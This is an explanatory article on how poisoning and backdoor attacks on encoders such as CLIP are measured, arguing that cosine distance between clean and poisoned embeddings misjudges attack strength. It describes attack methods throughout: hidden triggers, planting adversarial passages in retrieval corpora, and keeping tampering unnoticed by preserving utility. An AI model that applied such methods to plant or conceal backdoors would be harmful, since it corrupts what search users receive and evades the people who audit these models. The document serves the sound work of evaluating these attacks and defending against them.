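# Cosine distance between clean and poisoned embeddings as a measure of attack strength, and where it fails

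## Encoders, poisoning and retrieval

An encoder is a model that turns a text or an image into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called the input's embedding. Search engines use encoders to match a query with documents or pictures by meaning, finding the items whose embeddings are closest to the query's. In a poisoning attack, an attacker manipulates the training data so that the trained encoder works incorrectly on inputs the attacker chose. To measure the attack's strength, researchers often give the same input to a clean encoder and a poisoned one of the same architecture, then compute one minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. This is the clean–poisoned distance, which measures how far apart the two embeddings are in direction.

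A measure of attack strength lets researchers compare attacks and tell whether a defence has weakened one. It can also help them find the vulnerable component of a system. For example, in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) poisoned a model with a text encoder and an image encoder, and asked which modality was more vulnerable.

### Embeddings and the angle between them

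The position of embeddings relative to one another matters more than any single number inside them, which usually means little by itself. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis describe the aim of contrastive training as learning a map that gives similar objects close embeddings, as measured by a simple distance such as Euclidean or cosine distance.

The cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

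$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them, so it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). Cosine distance is $1-\cos(u,v)$ and ranges from 0 to 2.

The vectors $u=(3,4)$ and $v=(4,3)$ both have length 5, and their dot product is 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 and their cosine distance is 0.04. The vector $(-4,3)$ is perpendicular to $u$, so its cosine distance from $u$ is 1. The vector $(-3,-4)$ points the opposite way from $u$, so its cosine distance is 2. The vector $(6,8)$ is twice as long as $u$ but points the same way, so its cosine distance is 0.

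Small distances are easy to underrate. A distance of 0.04 corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, and doubling that angle roughly quadruples the distance, to 0.16. (For vectors of length 1, cosine distance is exactly half the squared Euclidean distance.)

### How CLIP brings texts and images together

Much of the work on poisoned encoders uses CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced at OpenAI in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for texts, whose outputs share an embedding space. A photograph of a dog and the sentence "a photo of a dog" should end up near each other in that space, even though different networks embed them.

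Radford and colleagues trained both encoders together, from scratch, on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. At each training step, the encoders embed the images and texts in a batch of $N$ pairs. The training code scales every embedding to length 1, so the dot product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity, and fills an $N\times N$ table with the similarity of every image to every text. The $N$ real pairs are on the diagonal, and the other $N^2-N$ entries are wrong pairings. Their batch size was 32,768, which gives more than a billion wrong pairings per step.

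Training pushes the diagonal entries up relative to the rest. Write $s_{ik}$ for the cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $k$. The image half of the loss, in the form that *VeCLIP* (2023), a later paper on better captions for CLIP training, sets out, is

$$L_I=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right text for image $i$, among all the texts in the batch. The text half, $L_T$, does the same for each text over all the images, and the full loss is the average of the two halves. The learned temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities.

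Suppose a batch holds only two pairs, and an image scores 0.3 with its own text and 0.2 with the other. At a temperature of $\tau=0.07$, the starting value used by Radford and colleagues, the right text gets a probability of about 0.81. At 0.01, the lowest value they allowed, it gets more than 0.9999. Scores of 0.8 and 0.7 would give the same probabilities, because each term of the loss depends only on the gaps between the scores it compares. So training requires a matching text and image to score higher than the mismatched pairs they are compared with, but not to have a high similarity in absolute terms.

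### Search as ranking by similarity

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of retrieval for systems that feed search results to a language model. A trained encoder $E$ embeds the query $q$ and each document $D_i$, a function $\sigma$ scores the similarity of the two embeddings, and the system returns the $k$ documents with the highest $\sigma(E(q),E(D_i))$. In an image search engine built on CLIP, the text encoder embeds the query and the image encoder embeds the pictures.

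Suppose the query's embedding is again $(3,4)$ and three pictures have the embeddings $A=(4,3)$, $B=(0,5)$ and $C=(10,0)$. Their cosine similarities to the query are 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60, so the engine shows the user A, then B, then C, without the scores.

Some systems rank by the plain dot product (also called the inner product) without scaling the embeddings to length 1. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) mainly studied text retrievers of this kind in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. In the example, the dot products are 24, 20 and 30, and C moves from last place to first only because its vector is long. Cosine distance ignores length, so it misses part of what determines the ranking on such a system. CLIP avoids this problem because it scales its embeddings to length 1.

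Classification with CLIP is the same operation with the roles reversed. The user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a stop sign", and CLIP assigns a picture to the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to it. *Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026) sorts applications of CLIP by the output they use: image embeddings alone (for instance, as input to a separately trained classifier), text embeddings alone, or the image–text score, which search relies on. Damage to one encoder can therefore affect one application but not another.

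### How attackers poison a retrieval system

"Poisoning" covers several different attacks, not all of which change the encoder. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use "data poisoning" for attacks in which the adversary controls part of the training data.

CLIP-style models are exposed to poisoning because their training data come from the open internet without human review. Carlini and Terzis inserted three manipulated examples into a training set of three million and got a chosen picture misclassified as a chosen class in 40% of trials. However, an attacker has less control over these models than over an ordinary classifier. A false image–text pair enters the same loss as the true pairs, and training can reduce that loss by moving the image's embedding, the text's embedding,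 or both. Which encoder the poisoning affects more depends on the training and on how the attacker composed the examples, so it is not obvious which one is more vulnerable.

A backdoor is misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Carlini and Terzis used a small checkerboard patch, and the goal was for any picture with the patch to receive the attacker's label. Manipulating 0.01% of the training data made this work about half the time. A trigger need not look artificial. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) uses grammatical errors, and the text retriever behaves normally until a user makes one. Test inputs for measuring a backdoor must contain the trigger, since the backdoor may have no visible effect on clean inputs.

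An attacker can also tamper with a finished model instead of its training data, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) considers an attacker who alters a clean pre-trained image encoder and publishes the result for others to download. The attack also counts as a backdoor, because that term refers to when the misbehaviour appears, whereas "model poisoning" refers to how the attacker introduces it.

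In corpus poisoning, the attacker writes malicious documents whose embeddings are close to those of many queries and adds them to the collection that the system searches. Zhong and colleagues added ten such passages to a collection of 2.6 million, and the retriever Contriever placed at least one of them among its first 20 results for 98.1% of the test queries. The attack does not change the encoder, so the clean–poisoned distance is exactly zero for every input.

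The attack with grammatical errors combines poisoned training data with planted passages. Tran and colleagues also describe backdoors that consist entirely of planted documents, which an unmodified retriever returns only when the query contains the trigger. A trigger therefore doesn't prove that anyone changed the encoder, so an evaluator has to know which parts of the system the attacker could reach before choosing what to measure.

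### Scoring the attack on a ranked list

The measures of retrieval success all start from the position of the attacker's target in the list of results. Suppose an attacker wants texts about bicycles to bring up pictures of clocks. The collection holds 100 pictures, two of them of clocks, and an evaluator runs four bicycle queries through the poisoned model:

| Query | Ranks of the two clock pictures | Best rank | 1 / best rank |
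|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 17 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 and 64 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 8 and 30 | 8 | 0.13 |

Hit@K is the share of queries for which at least one target is among the first K results. Only query 1 has a clock in first place, so Hit@1 is 0.25. Three of the four queries have a clock in the first five results, so Hit@5 is 0.75. All four have one in the first ten, so Hit@10 is 1.

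MinRank is the rank of the best-placed target. Yang and colleagues average it over queries, which gives (1 + 3 + 2 + 8)/4 = 3.5. Lower values mean a stronger attack. Xiang and colleagues report mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the best rank and gives 0.49 here. For this measure, higher values mean a stronger attack, and the top ranks affect the result most.

These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. If the model ranked the 100 pictures at random, a clock would appear in the top five for about 10% of queries, and the highest-ranked clock would have an average rank of about 34. Yang and colleagues run the same search with randomly chosen texts as their baseline.

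Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker's intended outcome occurs, so it depends on how that outcome is defined. If the attacker wants a clock in the first five results, the rate in the example is 0.75; if only first place counts, it is 0.25. The denominator also varies. Zhong and colleagues define their top-k success rate per query, which is equivalent to Hit@K, so their 98.1% is a share of queries. In their targeted poisoning experiments, Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and reported the share that misclassified the chosen picture, so the 40% they report is a share of models.

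Utility is how well the poisoned model does its ordinary task on clean inputs. An attack that wrecks the search engine would quickly be noticed, so Jia and colleagues make preserving accuracy on clean inputs one of the attacker's two goals. Yang and colleagues also measure utility with Hit@K, this time counting the correct picture as the hit and comparing the poisoned model with the clean one. Suppose that for four ordinary queries the clean model puts the correct picture at ranks 1, 1, 2 and 4, and the poisoned model puts it at ranks 1, 2, 1 and 7. Hit@5 falls from 1 to 0.75, but Hit@1 is 0.5 for both models, so Hit@1 alone would miss the drop in utility.

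## Four cosine measures and the argument for using them

Hit@K and MinRank require queries, a collection to search and a known target. Cosine measures require only embeddings, so they take less computation. However, papers use similar names for at least four different quantities, and a high value means something different for each.

### Definitions

In the formulas below, $E$ is the clean encoder, $\tilde E$ is the poisoned one, $x$ is an ordinary input, $x\oplus t$ is the same input with the trigger $t$ added, and $y$ is the attacker's target. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) uses triggers such as a Cyrillic "o", which looks identical to the Latin letter, and targets such as the sentence "A photo of Rick Astley dancing". Each formula applies to a single input, and papers average the values over a test set.

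The clean–poisoned distance on ordinary inputs is

$$D_{\text{ordinary}}=1-\cos\big(E(x),\tilde E(x)\big)$$

A high value means that the poisoned encoder embeds everyday texts or images differently from the clean encoder. It does not indicate the direction in which the embeddings moved.

The clean–poisoned distance on triggered inputs is

$$D_{\text{triggered}}=1-\cos\big(E(x\oplus t),\tilde E(x\oplus t)\big)$$

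A high value means that poisoning changed how the encoder handles inputs with the trigger. *Apple of Sodom* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2022), a study of backdoors in sentence encoders, makes this comparison visually by plotting the embeddings of 200 sentences in two dimensions. The points from the clean and backdoored models largely overlap when the sentences lack the trigger and form separate clusters when they contain it. The plotting method, t-SNE, does not preserve distances, so the plot shows that the embeddings separate but not by how much.

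The trigger displacement compares an input with and without its trigger inside the poisoned encoder alone:

$$D_{\text{displacement}}=1-\cos\big(\tilde E(x),\tilde E(x\oplus t)\big)$$

A high value means that adding the trigger moves the embedding a long way. The attack may not be the cause, because an unmodified encoder also reacts to unusual characters. Struppek and colleagues built on an earlier finding that a single non-Latin character in a prompt can bias the images a model generates. Repeating the calculation on the clean encoder shows how far the trigger moved the embedding before the attack.

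One of the attacks by Chen and colleagues aims for the largest possible cosine distance, 2, by training the encoder to give a triggered sentence the exact opposite of its usual embedding. They tested it on pairs of sentences that people had scored for similarity, adding the trigger to the first sentence of each pair. In one version of the experiment, the rank correlation with the human scores was 0.79 for the clean encoder and −0.71 for the backdoored one. This near-reversal is expected because replacing $u$ with $-u$ changes the sign of every cosine similarity that involves $u$.

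Target similarity is the only one of the four quantities that depends on the attacker's target:

$$S_{\text{target}}=\cos\big(\tilde E(x\oplus t),E(y)\big)$$

A high value means attacked inputs have embeddings close to the target's. For an attack without a trigger, $x\oplus t$ stands for any input the attacker wants to redirect.

An example in two dimensions shows how far the quantities can differ. Suppose the target's embedding points at 90 degrees, and the clean encoder puts a prompt at 0 degrees without the trigger and at 10 degrees with it. Two poisoned encoders, A and B, both put the prompt at 5 degrees without the trigger. With the trigger, A puts it at 80 degrees and B at −60 degrees.

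| Quantity | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean–poisoned distance, ordinary input | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Clean–poisoned distance, triggered input | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Trigger displacement | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Target similarity | 0.98 | −0.87 |

Both encoders have the same distances between clean and poisoned embeddings, but the attack succeeded only in encoder A. Encoder B moved the triggered prompt's embedding just as far, but in the wrong direction.

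### Closeness to the clean encoder as preserved utility

Struppek and colleagues planted backdoors in the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written prompts. An attack success rate fits this setting poorly, they argue, because the result is a picture and success is a more qualitative matter than a right or wrong label. They therefore rely heavily on embeddings, and two of their metrics are averages over test captions $v$:

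$$\text{Sim}_{\text{clean}}=\operatorname{mean}_v\,\cos\big(E(v),\tilde E(v)\big)$$

$$\text{Sim}_{\text{target}}=\operatorname{mean}_v\,\cos\big(E(y),\tilde E(v\oplus t)\big)$$

$\text{Sim}_{\text{clean}}$ is one minus the average cosine distance between clean and poisoned embeddings on ordinary inputs. It is listed under model utility, so a higher value is better for the attacker, who wants the tampering to go unnoticed. $\text{Sim}_{\text{target}}$ is target similarity and is listed under attack success.

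They also report a z-score, which they adapted from Carlini and Terzis. It compares pairs of different captions $v$ and $w$ inside the poisoned encoder:

$$z=\frac{\operatorname{mean}\cos\big(\tilde E(v\oplus t),\tilde E(w\oplus t)\big)-\operatorname{mean}\cos\big(\tilde E(v),\tilde E(w)\big)}{\operatorname{var}\cos\big(\tilde E(v),\tilde E(w)\big)}$$

If the backdoor works, all triggered captions have nearly the same embedding, so their similarity to one another is far higher than that of ordinary captions. The formula does not include the target, so a high score means that the triggered captions cluster, but not necessarily near the target.

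The formula divides by the variance, whereas a conventional z-score divides by the standard deviation. Suppose ordinary pairs have an average similarity of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and triggered pairs average 0.9. The conventional score would be 7, but this formula gives 70. The paper's scores near 100 therefore do not mean 100 standard deviations.

In one series of experiments, Struppek and colleagues varied the weight that training gives to the backdoor relative to keeping ordinary embeddings unchanged. Each row below is an average over five encoders with different target prompts, with $\text{Sim}_{\text{clean}}$ converted to a distance. The last column is the share of test images that CLIP classifies correctly with the poisoned text encoder, compared with 69.8% for the unmodified encoder.

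| Backdoor weight | Clean–poisoned distance, ordinary inputs | Target similarity | z-score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.1 | 69.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 16 | 69.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 81 | 69.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 102 | 69.2% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 100 | 69.0% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 84 | 65.8% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.76 | −119 | 8.8% |

Between weights of 0.001 and 1, target similarity rises from 0.35 to 0.93 while the distance stays at 0.02. At higher weights the distance grows and accuracy falls, which supports treating a small distance as a sign of preserved utility. Anyone who used distance to measure attack strength would pick the encoders in the last row as the most successfully attacked. But their target similarity is lower than at a weight of 0.1, and they are nearly useless as classifiers.

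The z-score is also unreliable in the last row, where its standard deviation across the five encoders is 388. This is probably because the denominator comes from the poisoned encoder's own ordinary embeddings. If training damages these so badly that they bunch together, their variance shrinks and the score can become a very large positive or negative number.

### The same metrics in a privacy defence

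Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors*, use a backdoor for a benign purpose, which is to make CLIP forget people. A person's name acts as the trigger and a neutral word such as "human" as the target, so the text encoder treats a caption with the name as if it contained the neutral word. For image encoders, the person's face is the trigger and the average embedding of many faces is the target. They define three metrics:

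$$\text{Sim}_{\text{Clean}}=\operatorname{mean}_{x\in T}\,\cos\big(E(x),\tilde E(x)\big)$$

$$\text{Sim}_{\text{Backdoor}}=\operatorname{mean}_{x\in Z}\,\cos\big(\tilde E(x),\Delta\big)$$

$$\text{Sim}_{\text{Target}}=\operatorname{mean}_{x\in Q}\,\cos\big(E(x),\tilde E(x)\big)$$

Here $T$ holds generic inputs, $Z$ holds inputs with the name or face, $Q$ holds inputs with the neutral target, and $\Delta$ is the target embedding. $\text{Sim}_{\text{Clean}}$ has the same definition and role as in *Rickrolling the Artist*, but the other names are easy to confuse. Target similarity is $\text{Sim}_{\text{target}}$ in *Rickrolling the Artist* and $\text{Sim}_{\text{Backdoor}}$ here. In this paper, $\text{Sim}_{\text{Target}}$ compares the clean and modified encoders on neutral inputs.

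The paper also defines $\Delta$ inconsistently for text encoders. In the main text, the original encoder embeds the caption containing the neutral word, but in the appendix the modified encoder does. The appendix definition could give a high score even if the neutral word had moved towards the name rather than the reverse. $\text{Sim}_{\text{Target}}$ would reveal this, and its value of 0.99 for the text encoders means that the neutral captions hardly moved, so the choice of definition makes little difference to those results.

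A given cosine distance does not correspond to a fixed loss of accuracy, even among CLIP models. After Hintersdorf and colleagues removed 64 names from a text encoder, $\text{Sim}_{\text{Clean}}$ was about 0.99 and classification accuracy had fallen by 0.05 percentage points. After they removed 64 faces from the matching image encoder, $\text{Sim}_{\text{Clean}}$ was 0.95, a distance of 0.05, and accuracy had fallen by 4.73 points. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, a text encoder lost about four points at twice that distance, 0.10.

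Closeness to a clean model also serves as a training objective. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), Shen, Ji and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the clean language model as a reference while they insert a backdoor. To keep the backdoored model useful, they train its outputs on ordinary text to match the copy's. They measure the difference with mean squared error, which, unlike cosine similarity, also penalises changes in a vector's length.

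### Distance from the clean encoder as a sign of attack

Yang and colleagues interpret the distance the opposite way. They computed the average distance between clean and poisoned embeddings for CLIP's text and image encoders separately, and took the image encoder's larger value as a sign that it "might be more affected". They measured utility with Hit@K instead.

*Rickrolling the Artist* would therefore interpret a distance of 0.02 as a sign of a well-hidden attack, while Yang and colleagues would interpret it as a sign that the encoder was barely affected. Both treat the distance as an amount of change, but *Rickrolling the Artist* treats that change as an unwanted side effect, and Yang and colleagues treat it as the attack itself.

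The type of attack is part of the explanation. A backdoor has a trigger, so an evaluator can separate the inputs the attack should affect from those it should not. The attack by Yang and colleagues has no trigger and instead redirects ordinary sentences about a chosen subject, such as sheep, towards pictures of something else. An average over a general test set therefore combines the change the attacker wants with any side effects on unrelated inputs.

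Target similarity can also appear under a misleading name. In a second attack, Chen and colleagues map triggered sentences to a sentence of the attacker's choice. They report an "attack success rate" of 92% to 98% on similarity tasks, which they define as the similarity between the triggered text and the target text. Elsewhere they describe it as a rank correlation, but the pairs all have the same label, which makes a rank correlation undefined. The figure is most likely an average cosine similarity, and is not comparable with a success rate defined as the share of queries on which an attack works.

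### The argument, premise by premise

The case for using clean–poisoned distance as a measure of attack strength has three premises:

1. Poisoning changes the encoder.
2. The change appears as displacement of the encoder's embeddings.
3. More displacement means a stronger attack.

The claim that poisoning changes the encoder is true for poisoned training data and tampered models, but not for corpus poisoning, which leaves the encoder untouched. Any further training also changes an encoder, so such a change is not specific to poisoning. When Struppek and colleagues trained with a backdoor weight of zero, the distance was still 0.01, half the value for encoders with a working backdoor.

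The claim about displacement is also sound, provided the test set includes the inputs whose embeddings changed. An encoder affects the rest of a search system only through its embeddings, so a change to the encoder that alters any result must alter at least one embedding. For a backdoor, however, an evaluator may not know the trigger and so may leave those inputs out.

The premise that more displacement means a stronger attack is contested but plausible, because an attacked input that starts far from the target cannot reach it without moving. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, the average similarity between triggered captions and the target was 0.22 for the clean encoder and 0.89 for the encoders with a backdoor weight of 0.1. The embedding of a caption with exactly these values would start about 77 degrees from the target and end about 27 degrees away, so it would have to move at least 50 degrees.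 That is a clean–poisoned distance of at least 0.36 on the triggered input, compared with an average of 0.02 on ordinary ones.

This reasoning shows that a successful attack of this kind requires displacement. The premise needs the converse, that displacement indicates success, and encoder B in the example above is a counterexample. The reasoning also applies only to attacked inputs, so it sets no minimum distance for ordinary inputs, which are the ones an evaluator can measure without knowing the trigger.

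In *Rickrolling the Artist*, attacks of very different strength had the same distance on ordinary inputs, so the premise is not true in general. However, Struppek and colleagues trained their encoders specifically to keep that distance small. An attacker who can only add examples to someone else's training data has no such control, so distance might follow strength more closely in ordinary data poisoning.

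### Why researchers use the distance anyway

The distance requires no labels, so it can be computed on any large set of texts or images. Struppek and colleagues used 10,000 captions from a public dataset. On ordinary inputs, it also requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target, which someone investigating a suspicious model usually lacks. That person can't use target similarity or Hit@K without first guessing what the attacker wanted.

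Measuring cosine distance also avoids building a search engine. To compute Hit@K for a poisoned image encoder, an evaluator has to re-embed the whole collection for each version of the encoder. Computing the distance takes only two embeddings per test input.

Another advantage is that the distance varies continuously. With the four bicycle queries in the earlier example, Hit@1 can take only five values, and it doesn't change if a target moves from tenth place to second. A distance reflects small changes in the embeddings that have not yet altered any ranking, which can help when comparing similar attacks or following an encoder through training.

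Finally, an evaluator can compute cosine distance for each encoder separately. Rankings in CLIP depend on both the text encoder and the image encoder, so an evaluator cannot tell from a change in Hit@K which encoder changed.

The main drawback is the need for a clean encoder. If someone tampered with a public model, the original may still be available for comparison. If a company trained its model from scratch on internet data, there may be no clean version, and producing one would mean training a second model on data known to be free of poison.

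## The CLIP study in which distance and retrieval disagree

Measuring each encoder separately helps an evaluator only if the encoder whose embeddings move further also contributes more to the attack. Yang et al. (ICML 2023) measured how far poisoning moved the embeddings of CLIP's text and image encoders, then tested how well the attack worked when only one encoder could learn. The attack worked better with the image encoder on one retrieval measure and with the text encoder on another. The distance results also conflict on which encoder's embeddings moved further.

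### Sheep captions and aeroplane pictures

In the study, the owner of an image search engine fine-tunes a public CLIP model, training it further on new pictures and captions. The attacker can add a small number of picture-caption pairs to the training data but does not know the model's architecture and cannot control the training. The relevant attack pairs captions about one class of object with pictures of another, such as sheep captions with aeroplane pictures. It succeeds if sheep captions absent from the training data bring up new aeroplane pictures.

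Yang and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32, one of the public CLIP models, for ten epochs (passes through the data). They used two datasets, Flickr-PASCAL and COCO. Flickr-PASCAL combines about 32,000 photographs from Flickr with half of PASCAL, a set of 1,000 pictures in 20 classes. The other half of PASCAL is the test collection. COCO has about 123,000 pictures, of which 3,900 form the test collection. Each test picture has five captions, which gives the number of test queries in the last row below.

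| | Flickr-PASCAL | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | sheep captions retrieve aeroplanes | boat captions retrieve dogs |
| Mismatched training pairs | 125 (0.08%) | 1,420 (0.24%) |
| Pictures in the test collection | 500 | 3,900 |
| Target pictures among them | 25 | 50 |
| Test captions used as queries | 125 | 250 |

On Flickr-PASCAL, 86% of the sheep captions returned an aeroplane in the first five results, and the highest-ranked aeroplane had an average rank (MinRank) of 2.2. The attack was weaker on COCO, where 21% of the boat captions returned a dog in the first five results and MinRank was 15.3. A random ordering of the pictures would give a MinRank of about 19 on Flickr-PASCAL and 76 on COCO. The public CLIP model, before any fine-tuning, had MinRanks of 48 and 127. These values are higher than random because a working search engine places aeroplanes low in the results for a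 sheep caption.

Poisoning hardly worsened the results of ordinary searches. On Flickr-PASCAL, the share of captions whose own picture appeared in the first ten results was 0.968 for the poisoned model and 0.971 for a model fine-tuned on clean data. On COCO, the poisoned model did slightly better than the clean one, 0.866 against 0.836.

### Larger distances for the image encoder

Yang and colleagues measured the distance between the poisoned model's embeddings and those of a model they had fine-tuned on clean data, so both models had moved away from the public CLIP. A bar chart in the main text shows a larger average distance for pictures than for captions on both datasets, so they suspected that poisoning had affected the image encoder more.

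The paper does not report the distance between two clean models fine-tuned with different random seeds, so a reader cannot tell how much of either average distance the poison caused.

The averages also appear to cover the whole test collection, most of which has nothing to do with the attack. Sheep captions make up 5% of the Flickr-PASCAL test captions, and boat captions make up 1.3% of those in COCO. If the mismatched pairs moved every sheep caption by an extra 0.2 and no others, the average for the text encoder would rise by only 0.01. Small differences in how the two models embed everything else could therefore hide a strong effect on the attacked captions.

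In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues used the distance both to measure utility and to indicate which encoder the attack had affected more. The ICML version no longer lists it as a measure of utility.

### Training one encoder at a time

Yang and colleagues then ran a more direct test. They repeated the attack with the text encoder's weights frozen, so that only the image encoder could learn from the mismatched pairs. They also froze the image encoder and trained the text encoder. With both encoders frozen, the model is the public CLIP.

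| Dataset | Encoders trained | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | Hit@20 | MinRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr-PASCAL | both | 0.280 | 0.864 | 0.936 | 1.000 | 2.19 |
| | image only | 0.200 | 0.856 | 0.920 | 0.984 | 3.02 |
| | text only | 0.256 | 0.792 | 0.912 | 0.960 | 3.47 |
| | neither | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.120 | 47.92 |
| COCO | both | 0.012 | 0.212 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 15.28 |
| | image only | 0.008 | 0.196 | 0.460 | 0.780 | 17.58 |
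| | text only | 0.032 | 0.280 | 0.500 | 0.748 | 23.22 |
| | neither | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.140 | 0.252 | 126.66 |

On both datasets, training the image encoder alone gives the attacker a better average position (MinRank) than training the text encoder alone, but training the text encoder alone puts the target in first place more often (Hit@1). The better encoder to train would therefore depend on which of these results the attacker wants.

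Yang and colleagues say that poisoning the text encoder gives a higher Hit@K than poisoning the image encoder when K is small. How small depends on the dataset. On Flickr-PASCAL, the text encoder leads only at Hit@1, and the image encoder is ahead by Hit@5. On COCO, the text encoder leads up to Hit@10, and the image encoder is ahead by Hit@20.

Hit@1 and MinRank can disagree because MinRank is an average over all queries, so a few very bad ranks can raise it. They also disagree in the paper's test of a defence, in which Yang and colleagues further fine-tuned the poisoned Flickr-PASCAL model on clean data from another dataset. With the highest of three learning rates, MinRank rose to 89, which is worse for the attacker than the 51 in an unattacked baseline. Yet an aeroplane still ranked first for 17 of the 125 sheep captions, a Hit@1 of 0.136, compared with 0.024 in the baseline.

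### Five repeats of the frozen-encoder test

Differences of this size could come from chance in a single training run. In the earlier version of the paper, which has the same figures for the frozen-encoder test, Yang and colleagues mention one fixed random seed, so each row in the table above probably describes one run. For the ICML version, they repeated the Flickr-PASCAL experiment five times. The table below gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

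| Encoders trained | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | MinRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.208 (0.065) | 0.861 (0.039) | 0.958 (0.017) | 2.44 (0.44) |
| image only | 0.130 (0.007) | 0.834 (0.024) | 0.955 (0.017) | 2.82 (0.22) |
| text only | 0.251 (0.041) | 0.754 (0.029) | 0.883 (0.022) | 3.78 (0.18) |

The repeated runs support the disagreement between the two measures. When only the text encoder was trained, an aeroplane ranked first for about 31 of the 125 sheep captions on average, compared with about 16 when only the image encoder was trained. MinRank was again better when only the image encoder was trained, by almost one full rank. If the runs are independent, each gap is more than six times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps on this dataset.

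Training the text encoder alone gave a higher average Hit@1 than training both encoders together, although the results of joint training varied a good deal between runs. Training both encoders therefore does not guarantee the strongest attack on every measure.

The model with both encoders frozen had an average MinRank of 84 with a standard deviation of 20 across the repeats, although a model that never trains should rank the same pictures in the same order every time. The repeats therefore probably differ in their test data as well as in their training, but the paper does not explain what changed. The image-only model's Hit@1 was 0.200 in the original run, far outside the range of the repeats, so their standard deviation of 0.007 probably understates how much that figure can vary.

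Yang and colleagues report that every comparison was statistically significant except the one between the joint and image-only models on Hit@1. This cannot be true of the Hit@50 comparisons among the three trained models, because all three scored exactly 1 in every repeat, which leaves no difference to test. The averages and standard deviations still show clear gaps between text-only and image-only training on Hit@1 and MinRank.

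### The contradiction in the appendix

The appendix also reports five repeats of the distance measurement on Flickr-PASCAL. The average distance was 0.103 for captions and 0.094 for pictures. A paired t-test, which checks whether a difference is consistent across runs, gave a p-value of 0.0071. Yang and colleagues concluded that poisoning changes the text encoder more than the image encoder, the opposite of their conclusion in the main text.

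Yang and colleagues worried that having several captions per picture might distort the comparison, so they repeated the attack on balanced versions of both datasets, with one randomly chosen caption per picture. The results, reported in the appendix, again favoured the image encoder.

| Distance measurement | Captions | Pictures | Encoder that moved further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text, both datasets | bar chart only | bar chart only | image |
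| Five repeats, Flickr-PASCAL | 0.103 | 0.094 | text |
| Balanced Flickr-PASCAL | 0.044 | 0.047 | image |
| Balanced COCO | 0.047 | 0.064 | image |

The published ICML version contains all of these results. Its main text cites the balanced datasets as support for the bar chart but does not mention that the five repeats gave the opposite result. The paper does not explain the reversal, and its figures alone are not enough to identify the cause.

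On Flickr-PASCAL, the evidence for the text encoder is statistically stronger than the evidence for the image encoder. Five repeated runs show a gap of 0.009 in favour of the text encoder, with standard deviations of about 0.003. The balanced comparison shows a gap of only 0.003 in favour of the image encoder and has no measure of variation. If the balanced runs varied as much as the repeats, that gap could easily be chance. COCO has a clearer gap in favour of the image encoder, 0.017 on the balanced set, but the paper reports no repeated distance measurements for COCO.

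The disputed difference is also small. A cosine distance of 0.103 between a caption's clean and poisoned embeddings corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, and a distance of 0.094 for a picture corresponds to about 25 degrees. But in the repeated retrieval tests on the same dataset, training only the text encoder gave nearly twice the Hit@1 of training only the image encoder.

Whichever distance result is correct, it agrees with one retrieval measure and disagrees with the other:

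| If this encoder moved further | Distance agrees with | Distance disagrees with |
|---|---|---|
| Image (bar chart, balanced datasets) | MinRank | Hit@1 |
| Text (five repeats on Flickr-PASCAL) | Hit@1 | MinRank |

Hit@1 and MinRank rank the encoders in opposite orders, so part of this conflict would arise with any measure that gives each encoder a single score. The study is therefore weak evidence that cosine distance is worse than another such measure. It is better evidence that which encoder is more vulnerable depends on what the evaluator counts as success, a choice that evaluators make without noticing when they rely on distance.

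### Equal success at half the distance

The balanced datasets allow a comparison that does not depend on which encoder moved further. On the full Flickr-PASCAL data, the average distances in the five repeats were 0.103 for captions and 0.094 for pictures. With one caption per picture, they fell by about half, to 0.044 and 0.047. If distance measured attack strength, the attack should have become much weaker.

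| Flickr-PASCAL, both encoders trained | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | MinRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All captions, average of five runs | 0.208 | 0.861 | 0.958 | 2.44 |
| One caption per picture | 0.160 | 0.848 | 0.944 | 2.90 |

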